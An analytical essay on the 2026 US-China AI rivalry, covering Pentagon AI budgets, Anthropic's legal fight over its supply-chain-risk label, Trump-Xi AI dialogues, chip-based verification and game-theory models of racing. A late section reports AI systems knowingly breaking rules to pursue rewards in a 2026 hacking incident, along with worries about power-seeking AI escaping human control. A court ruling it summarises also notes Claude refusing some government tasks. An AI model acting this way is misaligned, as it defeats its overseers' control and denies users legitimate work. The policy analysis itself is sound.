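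Private companies are investing about $800 billion in American data centres in 2026, so even if the Pentagon spent the whole $46 billion in one year, it would spend less than 6% as much. Commercial motives explain most of America's AI build-up. They don't explain why the Pentagon would want its own supercomputers, but officials say it wants them because its offices now waste money by buying chips separately.

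The Pentagon's request would increase AI spending fast enough for an arms race, but the budget without the extra bill mostly would not. An arms race also requires a rival that is speeding up. The PLA's published AI awards grew by about 20% between 2023 and 2024, but this evidence is too old and incomplete to show whether China is now matching the American pace.

### Which programmes cite China

The 2027 budget explicitly links little of its spending to China. Its section on deterring China lists $11.7 billion for bases, forces and exercises in the Pacific and $2 billion for Taiwan, which together make up less than 1% of the total. In the section on AI, officials wrote that the new supercomputers were needed "to win the AI arms race", but they did not name an opponent.

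The omission means little by itself. Deterring China is one of the four main aims of the 2026 defence strategy that the budget is meant to carry out, and China is the only country that could be in a close AI race with the United States. Replicator's sponsors openly named China in 2023. The administration may prefer not to name it while Trump seeks what the budget calls a "stable and fair relationship".

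Other motives are visible. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes Trump's January announcement that military spending should be $1.5 trillion because of "these very troubled and dangerous times". The largest part of the mandatory request, $113 billion, is for the defence industry, and officials link it to Trump's plan to revive American manufacturing. Huntington would not have counted weapons bought to help an industry as part of an arms race. Yet $48.7 billion of the $113 billion is for critical minerals, and China's export controls have given Washington good reason to worry about their supply.

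The wars in Ukraine and Iran have also shown militaries what drones can do, so the Pentagon would still want many drones even if China stopped buying them.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, is the fullest record of the later dispute. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for about two years. It also gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

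In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that putting Claude on GenAI.mil would require the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans.

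American military policy, last revised in 2023, regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have settled this disagreement, because the Pentagon would still have been free to do what Anthropic objected to.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

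Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade any company doing business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with it. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

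The "supply-chain risk" label is more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Neither Trump nor Hegseth accused Anthropic of such ties, and neither mentioned China when announcing the ban.

### Bans and exceptions

The government still seemed open to working with Anthropic after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the bans.

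In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the NSA was soon using it. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, says that the agency tested Mythos on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official used the language of an arms race to argue against the Pentagon's ban, comparing giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament".

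The Air Force also changed its orders to contractors. In mid-July it told several of the largest defence companies to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it said they did not have to do so immediately, though it might change the order again depending on what the courts decided.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled on his use of one of the laws, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly criticising the government, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

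Lin's main evidence was that officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential days before he called it a danger. The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. MeriTalk reported that Lin made her block on the bans permanent but left the department free to choose another supplier. About a week later, Michael insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

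Michael could say so because Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review exclusions under that law. On 25 September that court ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", friend or enemy, may manipulate how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

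Lin and the majority read some of the same events differently. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

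The emails make it hard to believe that officials seriously expected sabotage. But a military has other reasons to avoid a supplier that objects to some of its missions. A commander who relies on a model in battle has to know that it will do what the orders require, and elected governments, rather than companies, are supposed to decide how wars are fought. These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons to forbid Boeing to use Claude in its civilian business.

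Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but cannot enforce the wider boycott. CCIA, a technology industry association, criticises the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

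### A weapon or a commercial product?

The dispute can support the view that the United States treats AI as arms. The government threatened to seize control of Anthropic's product or shut the company out of the market over its terms of use, which governments don't normally do to suppliers of office software. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude in autonomous weapons even though Hegseth said it had plenty of other suppliers. Trump described the issue as who decides how the military "fights and wins wars".

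The strength of this evidence depends partly on which judges were right about the motive. If the appeals court was right, officials acted because they thought a model that might refuse an order was dangerous in war, which is how a military should think about a weapon. If Lin was right, they mainly wanted to make an example of a critic, and might have treated a truck supplier the same way.

A dispute like this is also hard to imagine in a missile programme. Lockheed built the Polaris missile to the US Navy's order and could not have sold it to civilian customers. Anthropic had developed Claude for the civilian market and could afford to refuse the military. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, whereas it estimated that the bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, because so many of its customers also work for the government. It took the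 government to court and won at least part of its case.

That independence has limits. Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 did not end the project, and Anthropic's refusal did not keep language models out of the war with Iran, because the Pentagon had Grok. A company's refusal restrains a military only if no competitor will supply something as good. For a few months, Mythos came closest to having no comparable alternative, and the government made an exception for it.

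The AI Arsenal would reduce the Pentagon's dependence on rented computers, but not on the companies whose models run on them. To stop depending on those companies, the Pentagon would have to train its own frontier model or adapt an open-weight one, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

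## The Trump-Xi talks on AI in 2026

The two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI while their armed forces were buying it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about incidents, but they did not agree to limit what either country builds.

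### Before Trump's return

American and Chinese officials had held one earlier round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and no second round followed. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The promise came with no means of checking it. An outsider can't tell whether an officer at a command post makes a decision or just approves what a computer recommends. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles after an attack had killed the leadership, as a precedent for automating such decisions. But a promise can last without inspections if neither side gains much by breaking it, and it is hard to see what Washington or Beijing would gain by letting software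 start a nuclear war. Weaker nuclear powers that are falling behind may be more tempted to automate the decision.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

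By July the two sides were planning to discuss AI during Xi's return visit. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. They gave no proof, but their reaction suggests that in a tense rivalry even an offer to talk can look like a competitive move.

Trade negotiators from both countries discussed AI the weekend before the summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Sing Tao Daily reported that the two sides wanted a common understanding of major risks, such as AI agents that escape human control.

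### Comparing the official texts

The White House published its account of the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the 25th. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are similar but not identical.

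| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, as does China's account of the next summit, so Beijing hasn't adopted the new name, even if it did agree to it.

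Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between action against drugs and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, so Beijing doesn't seem to have treated it as the main topic of the summit.

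After the eight items, the Chinese text says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may do more to prevent a war than the AI channel, since it would connect the commanders of ships and aircraft. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

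### How the incident channel might work

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship in the Mediterranean in 1967, Washington used the link to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the ship. Similarly, if an AI agent running in a Chinese data centre accidentally broke into an American power company, Beijing could use an AI channel to report the accident before Washington mistook it for an attack.

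The Soviet missile build-up continued for years after the hotline between Washington and Moscow opened, so the United States and China could be in an arms race despite their new AI channel. The channel will also work only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert.

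Beijing seems to want detailed rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), from a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, describes three subjects for the next round. The two sides would agree on how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country doesn't. They would also give more countries a voice.

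Washington is likely to resist involving more countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The reporting rules would be difficult too, because a country that reports an accident also reveals what its models can do.

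### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

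Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng. According to some headlines afterwards, they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an NBC interview, quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), in which Trump said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and added that "we didn't get into the definition".

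In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account reports an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship rather than for AI, and it does not mention guardrails. No official American text seems to confirm Trump's phrase.

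The two leaders therefore probably expressed a shared interest in safeguards, but nothing suggests that they agreed on any particular one. Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. The administration had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists this tightening among the threats to the détente.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

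By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the next dialogue on AI had taken place. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October about its date and whether senior officials would attend, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a column by Abiri in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still carried a note that the dialogue was due that month. Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

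The Chinese government publicised September's exchange within days, so its silence about the November round suggests that the round was either delayed or produced little. Officials may also have met quietly, or they may count a conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

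### What an agreement could verify

An agreement to hold back needs much more checking than an agreement to talk, because a government that keeps its word while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if it had never signed.

Outsiders can count some parts of AI, as they can count missile silos, but other parts are as easy to hide as a laboratory. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, signed in 1972, limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count silos but couldn't see inside a missile. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year banned a whole class of weapons without any inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

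| What an agreement might limit | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them at the few factories that make them | Smuggled and stockpiled chips |
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures and electricity use | The building doesn't reveal what its chips are doing |
| Large training runs | Inspect records kept by the chips | Inspectors need access, and may learn secrets |
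| Algorithms | No practical way | They fit on a disk or in a researcher's head |
| Uses of open-weight models | No practical way | A copy can run on one server in a closed network |

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method for inspecting training runs in 2023. Each chip would regularly record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and developers would keep full records of their runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether the fingerprints matched a run the developer had declared.

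The sample could be small. If a country secretly used 2% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 150 chips at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one that was involved. This is true whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million, but inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

Size matters most for undeclared chips. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips when they trained V3, about 340 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP lasting 100 days would need:

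10²⁷ / (3.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 340,000 chips

At an illustrative 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 510 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city. A country would struggle to hide that from satellites. The same calculation for DeepSeek's V4-Pro gives about 3,300 chips drawing 5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Verification could therefore probably catch the largest training runs, but not a repeat of the run behind V4-Pro, one of China's best models of early 2026.

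Better algorithms would also undermine any fixed limit on computation. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year (again an illustrative rate), a model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need only about 10²⁵ after a little over four years. Rendall and colleagues accept that in the long run, such improvements would probably make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification could delay this by several years, which would be very valuable if researchers used the time well. Each government would also have to let its main rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres, at a time when Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

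### The payoffs of racing

A version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, with a lower payoff when both countries race, shows why an unverified agreement is fragile. The American payoff comes first.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is again the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term used in the title of RAND's 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*.

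Whether the real competition is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the winner gains. Suppose a lead brings only an ordinary commercial advantage, so that racing alone is worth 2.5 and being left behind is worth 1.5. Each government would then do better to hold back, whatever the other did, even without a treaty. People who think a short lead in AGI would be decisive and people who think it would soon be lost therefore disagree about which game the two governments are playing.

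Now keep the original payoffs but suppose that racing carries a chance p of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is worth 4(1 − p), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once p exceeds 1/4. Restraint is then the best answer to restraint. Racing is still the best answer to racing, since 1 − p is more than nothing. Each government's choice now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race:

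| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Restraint is better if the rival's chance of racing is below |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | Never |
| 30% | 22% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |

Verification helps here. If the risk of disaster is 30%, a government that thinks its rival is 40% likely to cheat should race, but if inspections lower the chance of cheating to 10%, it should hold back. The two governments also have to agree about the danger. If Beijing thinks the risk is 40% and Washington thinks it is 5%, Washington will race, and Beijing's best response will be to race too.

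The payoffs treat a disaster as no worse than losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might think this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". If a disaster is much worse than losing, say a payoff of −16, restraint becomes the best response to restraint at a risk of only 5%. And if each racing country adds its own 6% risk (the exact threshold is 1/17), a country should hold back even when its rival races, because joining in nearly doubles the chance of disaster. The case for restraint whatever China does therefore depends on believing both that a disaster would be much worse than losing and that a second racer makes it more likely.

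### How close races affect safety

Governments and companies also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models developers who each have a skill level and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

Suppose two developers know that one is ahead by 0.3, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The one behind will drop all its safety measures if that lets it win. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore limit its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%.

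Suppose instead that each side thinks a safe victory by the other would be half as good as its own. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower would have to cut its own level to 0.3 to catch up, which would give it a 30% chance of a full success. Letting the leader win gives the follower a 60% chance of half a success, which is worth the same, so it has no reason to cut further. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

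The model supports both sides of the argument over racing. A longer lead is safer, as Aschenbrenner argued, if the leader uses it to work on safety. Less hostility is also safer, so the summits have some value even if they produce no limits.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that, in their model, the danger grows when developers know more about their own and each other's abilities. Inspections that revealed a very close race might therefore lead both sides to cut corners on safety. But the developers in the model cannot agree to stop, and the main purpose of inspections is to make such agreements possible.

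### Three dangers of racing

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States races to superintelligence, it could lose the race or provoke a war, or people could lose control of the technology altogether, in which case no country would win.

They describe several ways a race could lead to war. Like Scharre, they worry that militaries will automate more decisions. AI abilities are hard to count, so two governments might both expect to win. A state that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive lead might attack first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict.

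They also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy an AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They reply that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion might persuade a government to take a similar risk.

People could lose control of AI systems because it is difficult to give the systems the goals people intend. Developers reward a system for what it does and often can't tell why it does it. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems can knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking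 AI emerging by 2043. A race between the US and China leaves less time to research this problem and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together.

They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, partly because the secrecy and the controls on technology fall well short of those in the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers' open-weight models and detailed technical reports fit this view. But most of their sources on Chinese intentions date from April 2025 to April 2026. Since then, China has proposed export controls on AI technologies, its best-known developers have disclosed less about how they train their models, and Washington has tightened its own controls. The contrast with the nuclear race still holds, though less strongly than a year ago.

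Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research may succeed even if limits on AI fail, because neither country benefits if the other loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could similarly share alignment methods without waiting for a treaty.

In the game above, however, if shared safety research cut the risk of disaster from 40% to 20%, racing would again be better than restraint whatever the rival did. Two countries that had been holding back out of fear might then start to race, and each one's payoff would fall from 3 to 0.8. If they were already racing, the research would make them safer and raise each one's payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. Since there is no agreement to hold back now, sharing safety research looks worthwhile.

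### Would restraint invite cheating?

Supporters of racing reply that Beijing would sign an agreement and break it. They can point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, to the many smuggled chips already in China, and to how little outsiders know about Chinese companies' links with the state. An American president who held back would rely on inspections that can't detect algorithms, and if the inspections failed, the United States would get the worst payoff in the table. Chinese officials could make much the same argument about American companies, which don't publish their best models.

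The usual answer is that governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheats loses later what it gains now. With the original payoffs and no risk of disaster, a country that cheats gets 4 a year instead of 3 until the other side notices. After that, both race and it gets 1 a year. If it values each year's payoff at 80% of the previous year's, cheating leaves it worse off as long as the other side detects it within four years. Inspectors don't have to be perfect, and an agreement can begin with small promises that do little harm if the other side breaks them.

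This answer works only if there is a later round. If a year of undetected cheating gave one country an irreversible lead, the threat to resume racing would not deter it. The people most afraid of superintelligence therefore have the strongest reasons both to want an agreement and to distrust one. They would need inspections that detect cheating within weeks, before the cheating country could gain a decisive lead.
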